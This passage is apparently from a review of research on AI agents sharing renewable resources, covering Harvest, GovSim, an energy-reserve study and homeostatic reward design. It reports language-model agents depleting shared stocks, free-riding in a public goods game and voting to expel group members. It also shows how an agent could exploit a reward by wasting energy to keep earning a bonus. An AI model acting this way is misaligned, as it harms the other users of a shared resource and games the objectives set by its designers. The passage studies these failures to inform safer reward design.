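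These seven agents had nearly equal numbers of apples, with an average of 30 and a minimum of 28. Judged by its equality score alone, this group would have looked like one of the more successful ones.

Mohamed and colleagues also ran a control in which agents received an additional reward based only on their own earnings. Although this gave them no reason to care about anyone else, the harvest rose from 211 to 302 and the average apple was eaten at step 108. Depletion was still severe, but the change is large enough that no single baseline should be treated as the natural result of self-interest. A baseline depends on training details as well as incentives.

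There is less evidence on group size. In Cleanup, Mohamed and colleagues' plain PPO agents collected 373 apples in groups of three, 248 in groups of five and 313 in groups of seven. That is about 124, 50 and 45 apples per agent, which fits the expectation that larger groups do worse, but the totals vary too much between runs to establish a trend. None of these experiments involved more than twelve learners, so they can't show whether overuse gets worse as groups grow into the hundreds, as the economic models predict.

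### What the apple field leaves out

Real shared systems can have far more users, but newer studies do not always use larger groups. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) uses a version of Harvest with two agents, 16 apples and an eight-by-eight grid that both agents can see in full. Small environments make it easier to see why something happened, and they also take less computing time. Guo and colleagues report that training in *SocialJax* is at least 50 times faster than in Melting Pot on the same machine, so computing time is becoming a weaker reason to keep groups small.

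A more serious omission is permanent depletion. The agents in the 2017 experiment stripped their field for hundreds of episodes, but each new episode began with a full supply of apples. Their recovery depended on these resets, since the harvest only began to improve after about 1,500 episodes. Users of a real fishery or groundwater basin get one attempt. A policy that becomes sustainable only after many collapses would be of little use to them unless they could first train it in an accurate enough simulation.

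The resets also make regrowth much easier to learn. Agents in Harvest don't know the regrowth rule at the start, but the rule stays the same throughout training and they can see the apples around them. In a real system, the stock may be hidden and its growth rate may change from year to year. A learner would then have to decide how much to take before it knew how much was safe. The usual versions of Harvest don't test this kind of caution.

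Agents in these games also cannot make the resource larger. Perolat and colleagues set aside the problem of supplying the stock and studied only how agents divide what it produces. In Cleanup, agents can restore growth by cleaning, but the size of the orchard is fixed. An agent that could plant new trees or buy more computing capacity might relieve a shortage, but it might also use every addition to collect more.

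Harvest can also reveal only some kinds of runaway consumption. Each apple turns into a point as soon as an agent picks it up, so an agent cannot hoard apples or have more than it needs. These experiments document collective overdraw. Testing for over-accumulation requires an environment that defines how much is enough, such as the grid worlds with food and drink targets that Pihlakas describes.

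## Do language-model agents also deplete what they share?

Groups of language-model agents often exhaust a shared resource, even though they can read the rules before they start. In 2024, most of the models researchers tested emptied a simulated lake within a month or two. Newer models do better when there is plenty for everyone, but they still tend to deplete the resource once their combined needs exceed what it can renew.

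### Agents that get their goal from a prompt

A language model learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing, and further training makes it follow instructions. To use one as an agent, a researcher describes the situation in a prompt, asks for an action, carries out that action in a simulation and describes the result in the next prompt. The prompt also includes any goal. Unlike in reinforcement learning, the points the agent earns don't change the model, so each run normally starts from the same behaviour as the last.

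The agents in the apple game had to learn by trial and error that apples grow back near other apples, but a language-model agent's prompt can include how fast fish breed. This removes ignorance of regrowth as an explanation for overuse. However, a language-model agent can't improve over 1,500 failed episodes, so its first attempt counts, as it would in a real fishery. Its behaviour can also change with the wording of the prompt, which makes it hard to tell whether a result reflects the model or the instructions.

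The shared resource could be ordinary. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a team of agents that share a pool of credits for calling outside software. The pool refills every day, so if a few agents use it up in the morning, the rest can't work until the next day.

### The first GovSim experiments

The best-known test is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents, all copies of the same model, fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If the stock drops below 5 tons, the fishery collapses for good. A run lasts at most 12 months. Two other versions replace the fish with pasture or clean river water but use the same arithmetic.

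The five agents can take 10 tons each, 50 in total, from a full lake every month without depleting it. If each takes 11 instead, the lake starts the second month with 90 tons, the third with 70 and the fourth with 30. The agents then try to take 55 tons, and the fishery collapses.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each version. GPT-4o lasted all 12 months in 53% of its runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47%, GPT-4 Turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 7%. The eight other models in the main comparison never did, and most of them lasted only about a month. These models are now old, so their survival rates are mainly useful as a baseline.

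When Piatti and colleagues removed discussion between agents for the four most successful models, overuse rose by 22%. Most of the conversations they examined led agents to agree on catches at or below the sustainable level. When asked to choose a catch in isolation, no model picked a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time.

Piatti and colleagues suspected that the models failed to think through what would happen if everyone acted as they did. They therefore added a sentence to each agent's memory stating that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, and filled in the correct amount for that month. Groups lasted four months longer on average. They relate the added sentence to "universalization", the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also meant that the agents didn't have to calculate the amount themselves,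 and the number alone might have helped as much as the moral idea.

A selfish newcomer could disrupt even a successful group. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish sustainable fishing before a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted all 12 months fell from 53% to 33%.

### What newer models do

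In the 2024 experiments, the models that were better at working out sustainable catches also sustained the resource for longer. That relationship seems to have weakened. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) tested eleven mostly newer models in a different commons game. GPT-4o and o3 answered questions about the game accurately and sustained the resource well. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and o4-mini had nearly perfect scores on several of the same question sets, but their groups collapsed sooner. Apparently, agents can know the sustainable amount and still not keep to it.

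Newer models also struggle when supplies are tight. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a fishery based on GovSim. Each of the five agents needed 7 units of fish a round and left the game for good if its catch and savings fell short. In the easiest version, the lake could supply 50 units a round and the group needed 35. When agents could talk but couldn't pass binding rules, all five survived 12 rounds in 52.5% of runs.

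In a harder version, the lake gradually shrank until it could supply only 32.5 units. All five agents could still survive by saving fish from the early rounds, but only 5% of groups managed it. In the harshest version, the supply fell to 28 units, and every group lost at least one agent to starvation. Some loss was unavoidable because 28 units feed only four agents, but fewer than one agent survived on average, so most groups lost far more members than the shortage required.

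Groups that cannot talk can last longer if their agents are prompted to reason differently. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, removed the discussion from GovSim and varied only the instructions for how agents should reason. All the agents used the same model, Qwen3.5-35B. With a standard prompt to reason and then act, groups lasted a little over 3 of the 12 rounds on average. Three prompts that had each agent predict the others' behaviour produced averages of about 2, 4 and 5.5 rounds. Yuan and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the agents' predictions. An agent that expects the others to take a lot has a reason to take its share first, and copies of the same model all reach that conclusion.

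The paper's own prompt has each agent decide from the description of the situation whether the group has to divide the resource and, if so, what its own share is. Groups with this prompt lasted about ten rounds, and nearly as long when agents couldn't see what the others had taken before. The prompt gives the agents a strong hint, since it explains that a resource of this kind should be split into separate shares. Still, the results show that the model could sustain the resource without communication, although it did not do so with the usual prompts.

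### Does stronger reasoning make agents less cooperative?

Several experiments suggest that reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, cooperate less than conventional ones. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a public goods game, in which agents contribute to a common pool instead of taking from one. Seven agents each received 20 tokens a round for 15 rounds. The game multiplied all contributions by 1.6 and split the result equally. If all seven belong to the same group, an agent gets back only about 0.23 tokens for each one it contributes, so it earns most by contributing nothing while the others contribute everything. Agents could also join a group whose members rewarded and punished one another.

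Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues define free-riding as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. Four conventional models never free-rode and contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average and free-rode 69% of the time. Its explanations included the point that contributing nothing maximised its own payoff. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern across several economic games, including lower cooperation in groups where only some agents were reasoning models.

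These comparisons don't isolate reasoning, because the models also differ in their training. Testing one model at different reasoning settings is a fairer comparison. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did this with o3-mini, and its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high setting had only one run, in which 30% of the contributions counted as free-riding. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that more reasoning increases contributions, contrary to the main result.

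A public goods game may also be a poor guide to how agents harvest a shared resource. It has no stock to preserve, so an agent that reasons more about its own payoff will mostly find that it does better by free-riding. In a fishery, the same agent may also realise that overfishing will leave it with less to catch later. Reasoning could therefore lead a selfish agent to fish less, at least when it expects the others to do the same.

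Rehm's results fit this better than they fit a general decline in cooperation. In one part of the experiment, the agents could vote on binding laws, including ones that removed members. Under the harshest scarcity, 2.5% of groups completed all 12 rounds without starvation, and this rose to 27.5% when the agents reasoned at length. However, all eleven successful groups with extended reasoning had reduced their membership, so it's debatable whether this counts as greater cooperation.

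### The energy reserve under scarcity

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave the agents a harder task in July 2026. Four copies of one model shared the energy reserve from the earlier worked example for 24 rounds, with private batteries and wear on the reserve added. Each agent could store its daytime surplus in its battery or contribute it to the reserve, and it could reduce its nightly need of 10 units (kilowatt-hours) by up to 3. It could then request whatever it still needed from the reserve, and expensive grid electricity covered any shortfall.

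Each agent's goal, set in the prompt, was to keep its own electricity service going for as long as the run lasted. The prompt included a warning that heavy use would reduce the reserve's capacity, but no instruction to cooperate or protect the reserve. The agents couldn't communicate, see one another's past actions or find out how long the run would last. The rules limited each request to that night's unmet need, so agents couldn't hoard energy from the reserve, and any depletion had to come from the agents collectively drawing too much.

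The agents' joint need was always 11 units a round in the main conditions, while the fastest possible renewal was 13.75, 11.00, 10.00 or 9.17 units. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each of three models ten times in each condition and measured the result with what they call the reserve gap:

reserve gap = average over all rounds of max(0, M − S) / M

S is the stock at the end of the night, and M is half the reserve's current capacity, the level at which it renews fastest. A gap of 0 means that the reserve never ended a night below M. If it stayed at M for half the run and was empty for the other half, the gap would be 0.5. The average gaps were:

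| Model | Renewal 13.75 | Renewal 11.00 | Renewal 10.00 | Renewal 9.17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.576 |

All three models kept the reserve healthy when renewal could match their needs and depleted it when renewal couldn't. With renewal at 9.17, the reserve was practically empty at some point in 29 of the 30 runs. At least 93% of the grid electricity was used in the second half of the run.

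Fairly little restraint would have prevented this. With renewal at 9.17, the group needed to save 1.83 units a round, or slightly more counting wear on the reserve. That is about half a unit per agent, and each agent could switch off up to 3 units.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tested more reasoning, which apparently can help a lot, depending on the model. With renewal at 9.17, a higher reasoning setting cut Gemini's gap from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT's gap rose from 0.394 to 0.463, which could easily be chance, and Grok's barely changed, from 0.576 to 0.581.

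Another check tested whether slow recovery of the reserve explained the depletion. The researchers raised peak renewal to 13.5 units and the group's need to 16.2, which kept need at 1.2 times renewal, as in the harshest main condition. Depletion got worse, with gaps of 0.630 for GPT and Gemini and 0.717 for Grok.

### What would a rational agent have done?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated two benchmarks to judge whether the agents could have done better. Both deduct one point for each unit bought from the grid and half a point for each unit switched off, and discount later losses by a factor γ. In the first benchmark, a social planner chooses one policy for all four agents to minimise their total loss. In the second, which they call open access, each agent minimises only its own loss, given what the others do.

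The discount factor matters because saving energy lowers an agent's reward now and raises it later. Suppose an agent can switch off one unit tonight to avoid buying one from the grid 14 rounds later. Switching off loses it half a point. With γ = 0.95, the later purchase counts as a loss of 0.49 points today, so the two options are nearly equal. With γ = 0.90, it counts as only 0.23, so the agent would use the power now. The full calculation also includes regrowth and the other agents' use.

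At γ = 0.95, both the planner and the self-interested agents keep the reserve gap at zero in every main condition. At γ = 0.90, the self-interested agents deplete the reserve in both main scarcity conditions, with gaps of 0.356 and 0.582. The language models' gaps fall between these two sets of results. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that self-interest alone doesn't explain the depletion and that the models behave like impatient optimisers. They don't claim that the models have an internal discount factor, and they acknowledge that limited planning, a poor understanding of renewal or a failure to coordinate could produce the same behaviour.

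### Were the agents really short-sighted?

The fast-renewal result is hard to explain as the behaviour of an impatient optimiser. At γ = 0.90, self-interested agents in that condition would have a gap of 0.193, far below that of any of the models. A lower discount factor might explain the difference, but then GPT and Gemini would each need different discount factors in different conditions.

A much simpler rule fits Grok better. Suppose each agent stores its whole surplus, requests everything it still needs at night and never switches anything off. It does not weigh the future at all. Applying the experiment's published equations to this rule gives the last row below:

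| | Renewal 10.00 | Renewal 9.17 | Fast renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Self-interested optimisers, γ = 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Self-interested optimisers, γ = 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| Fixed rule: request the whole shortfall | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The rule matches Grok in all three conditions. It also matches the optimisers with γ = 0.90 in the two main conditions, probably because those optimisers had stopped holding back altogether. If so, agents with an even lower discount factor would produce the same gaps, and we can't tell from a match with γ = 0.90 whether an agent is mildly impatient or not planning at all. GPT and Gemini held back more than the rule would, but not enough to save the reserve.

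The same rule also keeps the reserve gap at zero when renewal is 11.00. After 24 rounds, the stock is just above the halfway mark and still falling. The models' good results in that condition therefore don't show that they were managing the reserve carefully, since agents that only took what they needed could have produced the same results.

The agents may also have misunderstood how the reserve renews. According to the prompt, inflow is higher when the reserve has room and zero when it is full. The prompt left out that inflow falls again once the reserve is less than half full. An agent that took this description literally could expect a depleted reserve to refill faster. It saw the expected inflow for the current round but had no record of earlier rounds, so it couldn't see that the expected inflow was declining.

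The benchmark may overstate how much restraint to expect from self-interested agents. Its policies are constant fractions, such as always switching off 20% of flexible demand, so an agent can't draw more when the reserve is fuller. This may make restraint in each agent's own interest, as advance commitment did in Amir and Nannerup's fishery. If self-interested agents that could react to the reserve's level would deplete it even at γ = 0.95, self-interest would be enough to explain the result.

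The lack of communication probably contributed, because talking helped so much in GovSim. But it can't be the whole explanation, since one of the prompts that Yuan and colleagues tested sustained a resource for most of the run without any messages. Hiding the other agents' past actions also made little difference in their tests. However, their agents could still see the stock, faced a simpler growth rule, and used a different model.

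It is also unclear how far the result extends to stronger models. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite are lighter versions, and Gemini's large improvement with more reasoning suggests that capability matters for at least some models. Rerunning the experiment with the full renewal formula in the prompt would be a simple way to narrow down the cause. If the agents then preserved the reserve, the original failure would more likely have come from misunderstanding how the resource renews than from impatience.

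## How is stability written into an agent's reward?

The trained agents in Harvest earned a point for every apple, however many they already had. A stability-based reward can instead penalise distance from a target, changes from one round to the next, or unpredictability in the environment or in other agents. Of these, only a target sets a level beyond which taking more lowers the agent's reward. The others reward any steady state, which can include an empty lake.

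### Reward as a reduction in need

The best-known version comes from neuroscience. Keramati and Gutkin proposed it in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011) to explain how animals learn to meet their bodily needs, and expanded it in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). The agent has internal variables h₁, h₂ and so on, such as its levels of water and glucose, and each has a target, marked with a star. The drive is the distance from those targets:

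D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The constants n and m control the shape of the drive. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁

Multiplying this reward by a positive constant would change its scale but not which policy is best.

With a single variable, n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the squared distance from the target. An agent with a private battery and a target charge of 10 units earns 7 points for going from 6 to 7 units, because the drive falls from 16 to 9. It earns 1 point for going from 9 to 10, loses 1 for going from 10 to 11, and loses 3 for going from 11 to 12. Each unit is therefore worth less than the one before, and units past the target have negative value.

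The same unit of energy can be worth 7 points or −3, so the agent can't learn when to stop unless it observes its own charge. Keramati and Gutkin suggest treating the internal variables as part of the state, though they warn that many such variables would make learning impractical.

### Why this reward keeps deviations small

Keramati and Gutkin prove that, under certain conditions, a policy that maximises discounted reward also minimises discounted drive. The proof is short. Starting from a drive of D₀, the discounted reward is

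(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice. D₁ has a coefficient of −1 in the first bracket and +γ in the second, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. D₂ is left with −γ(1 − γ), and so on. Collecting terms gives

discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The last bracket is the discounted drive. The agent can't change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive, so the path with the smallest discounted drive earns the most reward. With γ = 0.9 and a starting drive of 4, for example:

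| Drive at each step | Discounted drive | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 4, 4, 0 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 4, 9, 0 | 9 | 3.1 |

The proof requires γ < 1. With γ = 1, all three paths earn 4 points, because the agent regains on the way back whatever it lost on a detour. A γ just below 1 satisfies the proof but gives the learner only a weak signal. At γ = 0.99, the best and worst of these paths differ by only 0.09 points. Designers who raise γ so that agents give more weight to a slow-growing stock may therefore weaken this reward. They can avoid the problem by penalizing the agent for its current drive at every step instead of rewarding the change.

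The proof also assumes that the path ends at the target. If the run stops after w steps with some drive left, the discounted reward is smaller by a further γ^w × D_w, so the final state counts for more than it otherwise would. This term approaches zero as the run gets longer if the drive is bounded.

In the original model, the internal state doesn't change unless the agent acts. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, point out that such an agent needs to reach its target only once. They extend the theory to continuous time and to internal states that drift on their own. An agent whose battery loses 2 units a round has to take 2 units a round for as long as it runs, and the target only determines how much it takes to fill up at the start.

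The result concerns the discounted total, so it doesn't rule out a large deviation at a particular moment. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a fever, which raises the body above its normal temperature but helps it fight an infection. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent learned to warm itself in response to a cue that came before a cooling dose of ethanol. By the same logic, an agent that expects a shortage may charge its battery above the target.

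### A target band

Sometimes the exact level doesn't matter as long as it stays within limits. Suppose the target for a battery is 50 units, with the margin of 10 on either side that Pihlakas and Kuriakose use. The agent loses 10 points a round for each unit outside this band:

reward = −10 × max(0, |h − 50| − 10)

The agent starts with a charge of 36 units, uses 2 each round, and can draw up to 5 each round from the common supply. If it draws 5 in each of the first two rounds, its charge rises to 39 and then 42, which is inside the band. Drawing 2 a round then keeps it there. If it kept drawing 5, its charge would reach 63 in the ninth round and it would lose 30 points, then 60 in the tenth and 90 in the eleventh.

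If the same agent instead earns 1 point for each unit it draws, with no band, drawing 5 units earns 5 points however full its battery is, so it never stops drawing. After 100 rounds it has drawn 500 units and has 336 in its battery. With the band, it would have drawn between 204 and 224 units.

The range exists because every level inside the band earns the same reward. Two agents trained this way could settle 20 units apart. A single target avoids this, but it also makes the agent react to deviations too small to matter.

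A reward for consumption can undo much of this. A designer might leave one in place when adding a target, perhaps to help the agent learn to gather. Keramati and Gutkin use such a term, T, to model overeating. Very tasty food earns the extra reward T whether or not the agent needs it. If the agent is x units above its target and the food adds K units, a squared drive makes the reward for eating

x² − (x + K)² + T = T − 2Kx − K²

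Adding T has the same effect as reducing x by T/(2K), so the agent behaves as if its target were that much higher. In the simulation, agents with access to tasty food settled above the original target and ate more in total.

With a squared drive, the penalty for each further unit keeps growing until it outweighs the bonus. A penalty of 10 points per unit never gets steeper, so its effect depends on whether the agent pays it once or every round. Suppose the bonus is 12 points per unit drawn and γ = 0.95:

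| Penalty for excess | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|
| Squared drive, reward for the change | The agent stops about 6 units higher |
| 10 per unit outside the band, reward for the change | The agent never stops |
| 10 per unit outside the band, charged every round | The agent fills the band to the top, then stops |

In the middle case, each extra unit adds 12 points to the reward and subtracts 10, however full the battery is. When the deduction recurs, an agent that keeps one extra unit loses 10 points every round indefinitely, a total of 200 points after discounting.

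Even the recurring charge fails if the agent can waste energy. At 60 units, the agent can draw 5, use 2 and discharge 3, earning the bonus every round while staying within the band. It then takes as much from the common supply as the agent with no band, and any bonus above zero makes this worthwhile. The designer would have to remove the bonus or limit the amount drawn as well as the charge.

### Rewarding steadiness instead of a level

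A penalty on fluctuation doesn't require the designer to know the right level of consumption, but an agent can still gain reward by suddenly consuming more. In Pihlakas and Kuriakose's harvesting test, an agent whose running average is 3 units can harvest a fourth without penalty. Each unit beyond that incurs a half-point penalty, so if each unit harvested earns a point, the agent still gains half a point per extra unit. The running average then rises, which reduces the penalty for an equally large harvest next time.

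A more general approach is to reward the agent for being in familiar situations. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, whose title stands for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning", use the reward

reward = log p(s)

Here s is the new state and p is a statistical model of the states the agent has encountered so far in the episode. The rarer a state has been, the lower its reward. Suppose a shared reserve has averaged 30 units with a standard deviation of 2, and p is a bell curve. The agent then earns 4.5 points less when the reserve is at 36 units than when it is at 30. But after a long period with the reserve near zero, the agent would earn the most when the reserve stayed near zero.

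Critics of surprise minimisation often raise the "dark room" problem, the objection that an agent trying to avoid surprise should go into a dark room and stay there. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes a version by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes that there must be more to life than reducing surprise. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021) describes this behaviour in a learning agent. In an environment with a noisy room and a dark one, an agent trained with the SMiRL reward can learn to go to the dark room.

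Berseth and colleagues acknowledge that their agent may find trivial solutions in a static environment. They argue that realistic environments are unstable, so an agent must act to stay in familiar states. In Tetris, blocks keep falling, and an agent that does nothing soon faces a full and unfamiliar board. Their agent learned to play almost perfectly without any reward for clearing rows. In another game, enemies chased the agent, and it could reach a safe room only through doors that moved between episodes. It learned to accept more surprise early on to reach the calm room later, although it needed an extra reward for exploration to find the room.

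This reply doesn't help much with a shared resource, because depletion can make an unstable environment static. A healthy fish population varies from year to year with weather and breeding, while an empty lake stays the same, as does a bare patch in Harvest. An agent that minimised surprise could therefore have a reason to exhaust the resource, especially if it didn't need the resource to survive.

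Defenders of the free energy principle, a neuroscience theory that organisms act to minimise surprise, have a different answer. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* points out that surprise depends on the agent's model of the world, which can include innate expectations such as not being dehydrated. Most animals would find being shut in a dark room very surprising, so they would avoid it.

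Rewarding an agent for avoiding surprise can keep it stable if its expectations are fixed, but mainly because fixed expectations bring back the targets. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, an organism's drive, D, grows with its distance from a target state. They show that if the organism expects to be in state H with a probability proportional to e^(−D), then surprise equals drive plus a constant. An agent with these fixed expectations is therefore homeostatic. SMiRL instead learns what is normal from the agent's own history. Berseth and colleagues started this history with example Tetris boards, which the agent then reproduced. A designer could similarly start with records of a healthy reserve, but the model keeps updating, so a slow decline might gradually shift its estimate of normal toward low stocks.

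Surprise minimisation may be more useful as a small addition to another reward. In an energy-pricing task, *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) adds the SMiRL reward with a weight of 0.12 and reports steadier energy use. Steady use makes a system easier to run, but total consumption still depends on the main reward.

### Making other agents predictable

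Other agents are a major source of instability while they learn. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, reward an agent for getting its partner or opponent to keep the same strategy from one encounter to the next:

reward = (1 − w) × task reward − w × d(zⱼ, zⱼ₋₁)

Here zⱼ is the other agent's strategy in encounter j, d measures how different two strategies are, and w sets the importance of stability. In the simplest case, d is 1 if the strategy has changed and 0 if it hasn't. In most of the experiments, the agent can't observe strategies directly, so it infers them from the previous encounter.

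In one experiment, an agent had to get close to an opponent hidden somewhere on a circle. The opponent moved to a new position if the agent finished an encounter inside the circle, and stayed put if the agent finished outside. The agent learned to finish outside, which made the opponent easy to find. Wang and colleagues' measure penalises every switch of strategy, whereas the SMiRL reward can be high when an opponent keeps switching between two familiar strategies.

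The method works only if the agent can influence the other agent's strategy and at least one strategy will persist. Wang and colleagues say that stabilising shouldn't reduce the task reward in the long run if that persistent strategy is at least as good for the agent as any alternative. When they set w, the weight on stability, to 1 in a communication task, the agent stabilised its partner and ignored the task.

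When a group shares a reserve, stability in this sense isn't directly connected to conservation. The reward might help preserve an agreement to limit consumption, because an agent that overused the resource and provoked retaliation would lose points when the others changed their behaviour. But it would equally discourage an agent from disrupting a settled pattern of overuse.

### Combining several targets

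An agent usually has more than one goal, and the way a designer combines them determines whether it can neglect one. Consider again the agent that can gather 10 units of food or 5 of water in a given period, or divide its time between them. Suppose it needs 6 units of food and 3 of water, which would take 1.2 periods. Different rules lead to different choices:

| What the agent maximises | Food and water in one period | In two periods |
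|---|---|---|
| Sum of the amounts | 10 and 0 | 20 and 0 |
| Sum of their logarithms | 5 and 2.5 | 10 and 5 |
| Minus the sum of squared deviations from the targets | 5.6 and 2.2 | 6 and 3 |
| Food up to its target, then water up to its target | 6 and 2 | 6 and 3 |

A plain sum lets the agent neglect water because food always yields twice as much reward per unit of time. The logarithm and the squared deviation are both concave, so each further unit of the same good adds less reward. This pushes the agent towards the good it lacks, but only the rules with targets let it stop when it has time to spare.

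Setting targets doesn't prevent neglect by itself. Suppose the agent loses 10 points for each unit of shortage and has only 0.6 of a period to gather. It would gather 6 units of food and no water, because an hour spent on food still removes twice as many units of shortage as an hour spent on water. If the penalty used squared deviations instead, the agent would gather 4.8 units of food and 0.6 of water.

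Meeting thresholds in order makes sense when one need comes first, such as avoiding damage before earning a profit. But it can produce odd results under scarcity, since an agent that puts food first will accept any shortage of water to avoid a tiny shortage of food. If water came first in the example, the agent would gather 3 units of water and only 4 of food in one period.

Keramati and Gutkin's drive combines needs in another way, because the root applies to all of them together. With n = 4 and m = 2, an agent that is 3 units short of food and has no other needs earns 5 points for the next unit of food. If it is also 6 units short of water, the same food earns about 0.9 points, and a unit of water earns about 10.5. They compare this to the way thirst suppresses an animal's interest in food. The effect requires m to be above 1, and n must be larger than m for food to be worth more to a hungrier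 agent. (The 2011 paper gives these two constants in the opposite order, which would make food worth less to a hungrier agent.)

This can go wrong when the agent has a need that it can't correct. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* describes agents with four needs, each with a target of 5, and the same constants, n = 4 and m = 2. Halfway through training, the experimenters held one need at 20. If another need were then 1 unit short, correcting it would earn about 0.002 points instead of 1. The agent that learned from the combined drive stopped keeping the other needs near their targets and didn't clearly recover. A second agent, which used a separate learner for each need and chose the action with the highest total across their estimates, kept the other needs near their targets. The tiny rewards may explain part of the difference, but the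 value of 20 was also unlike any the networks had been trained on.

### Pihlakas's case for homeostatic goals

Besides giving an agent a stopping point, Pihlakas wants it to balance several homeostatic goals at once, so that a surplus of one thing can't make up for a lack of another. Pushing any quantity to an extreme then lowers the agent's reward. If this is right, a designer could remove much of the pressure to overconsume without predicting every harmful thing an agent might do.

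The calculations above support this for an agent that finds the best policy for its reward, as long as the penalties get steeper with distance and no bonus for consumption remains. Whether agents actually behave this way has to be tested, because Keramati and Gutkin's proof doesn't guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the best policy, and it doesn't cover a language model that gets its target from a prompt.

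An experiment could test three predictions of this claim. An agent with a target should stop consuming close to it, even when more is available. An agent with two targets should divide its effort instead of pursuing only the easier one. A group of agents with targets should leave more of a shared stock than a group with the same needs and a fixed reward per unit consumed. The last prediction is the least certain, because a drive based only on the agent's own condition doesn't take the stock into account.

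## Does a bounded goal guarantee bounded consumption?

A target can limit what one agent consumes, but several agents with modest targets may still need to use their shared stock faster than it renews. Even a single agent may stockpile far more than it needs if extra supplies make it more certain of staying within its target range. Several proposed methods can help discourage stockpiling and other extreme plans in a single agent, but none ensures that the agents' combined needs fit the supply.

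### When modest needs add up to too much

Suppose n agents each need d units a round to stay at their targets. Under logistic growth, the stock regrows by at most rK/4 a round, so it can last only if

nd ≤ rK/4

Meeting this condition isn't enough, because the stock must also be large enough to regrow that much. It holds steady when growth equals the joint need:

rS(1 − S/K) = nd

Multiplying both sides by K/r and rearranging gives S² − KS + ndK/r = 0. The quadratic formula then gives

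S = (K/2) × (1 ± √(1 − 4nd/(rK)))

If the joint need is below the maximum sustainable yield, the stock has two steady levels, one on each side of K/2. These merge at K/2 when the need equals the maximum yield. If the need exceeds that yield, the number under the square root is negative and the stock has no steady level.

For the energy reserve of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, with K = 60, r = 0.917 and a joint need of 11, the steady stocks are about 43.4 and 16.6. Near either one, each round multiplies a small deviation by 1 + r(1 − 2S/K), which combines the deviation itself with the change in growth that it causes. At 43.4 the multiplier is about 0.59, so the reserve makes up for a small loss. At 16.6 it is about 1.41, so a small loss gets 41% larger every round. The lower steady stock is therefore a point of collapse. A reserve that starts at 17 units slowly recovers to about 43, while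 one that starts at 16 can't meet the agents' needs in the ninth round. (These calculations leave out wear on the reserve and assume that it regrows before the agents draw from it.)

Adding agents brings the two steady stocks closer together. In the table, each agent needs 2.75 units a round, and the last column gives the largest one-off loss from which a reserve at its upper steady stock can recover:

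| Agents | Joint need | Point of collapse | Upper steady stock | Largest survivable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.50 | 6.8 | 53.2 | 46 |
| 3 | 8.25 | 11.0 | 49.0 | 38 |
| 4 | 11.00 | 16.6 | 43.4 | 27 |
| 5 | 13.75 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 0 |
| 6 | 16.50 | none | none | none |

With six agents and a starting reserve of 30, the reserve fails to meet their needs in the seventh round. The original agents have the same targets and take no more than before. Their rewards don't depend on how many other agents there are.

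A fall in supply has the same effect. With four agents, no steady stock is possible once r or K drops by more than 20%. In the harshest of the experiment's main conditions, r is 0.611 and the reserve renews by at most 9.17 units a round. A reserve that starts at 30 units falls below 20 after five rounds, and in the tenth round only about 3 units are available to meet a need of 11.

Homeostatic agents can then make the shortage worse. Each is about 2 units short after the tenth round, so it needs 4.75 units instead of the usual 2.75 in the next round to return to its target. The group's need rises from 11 to 19 units just as the reserve runs out.

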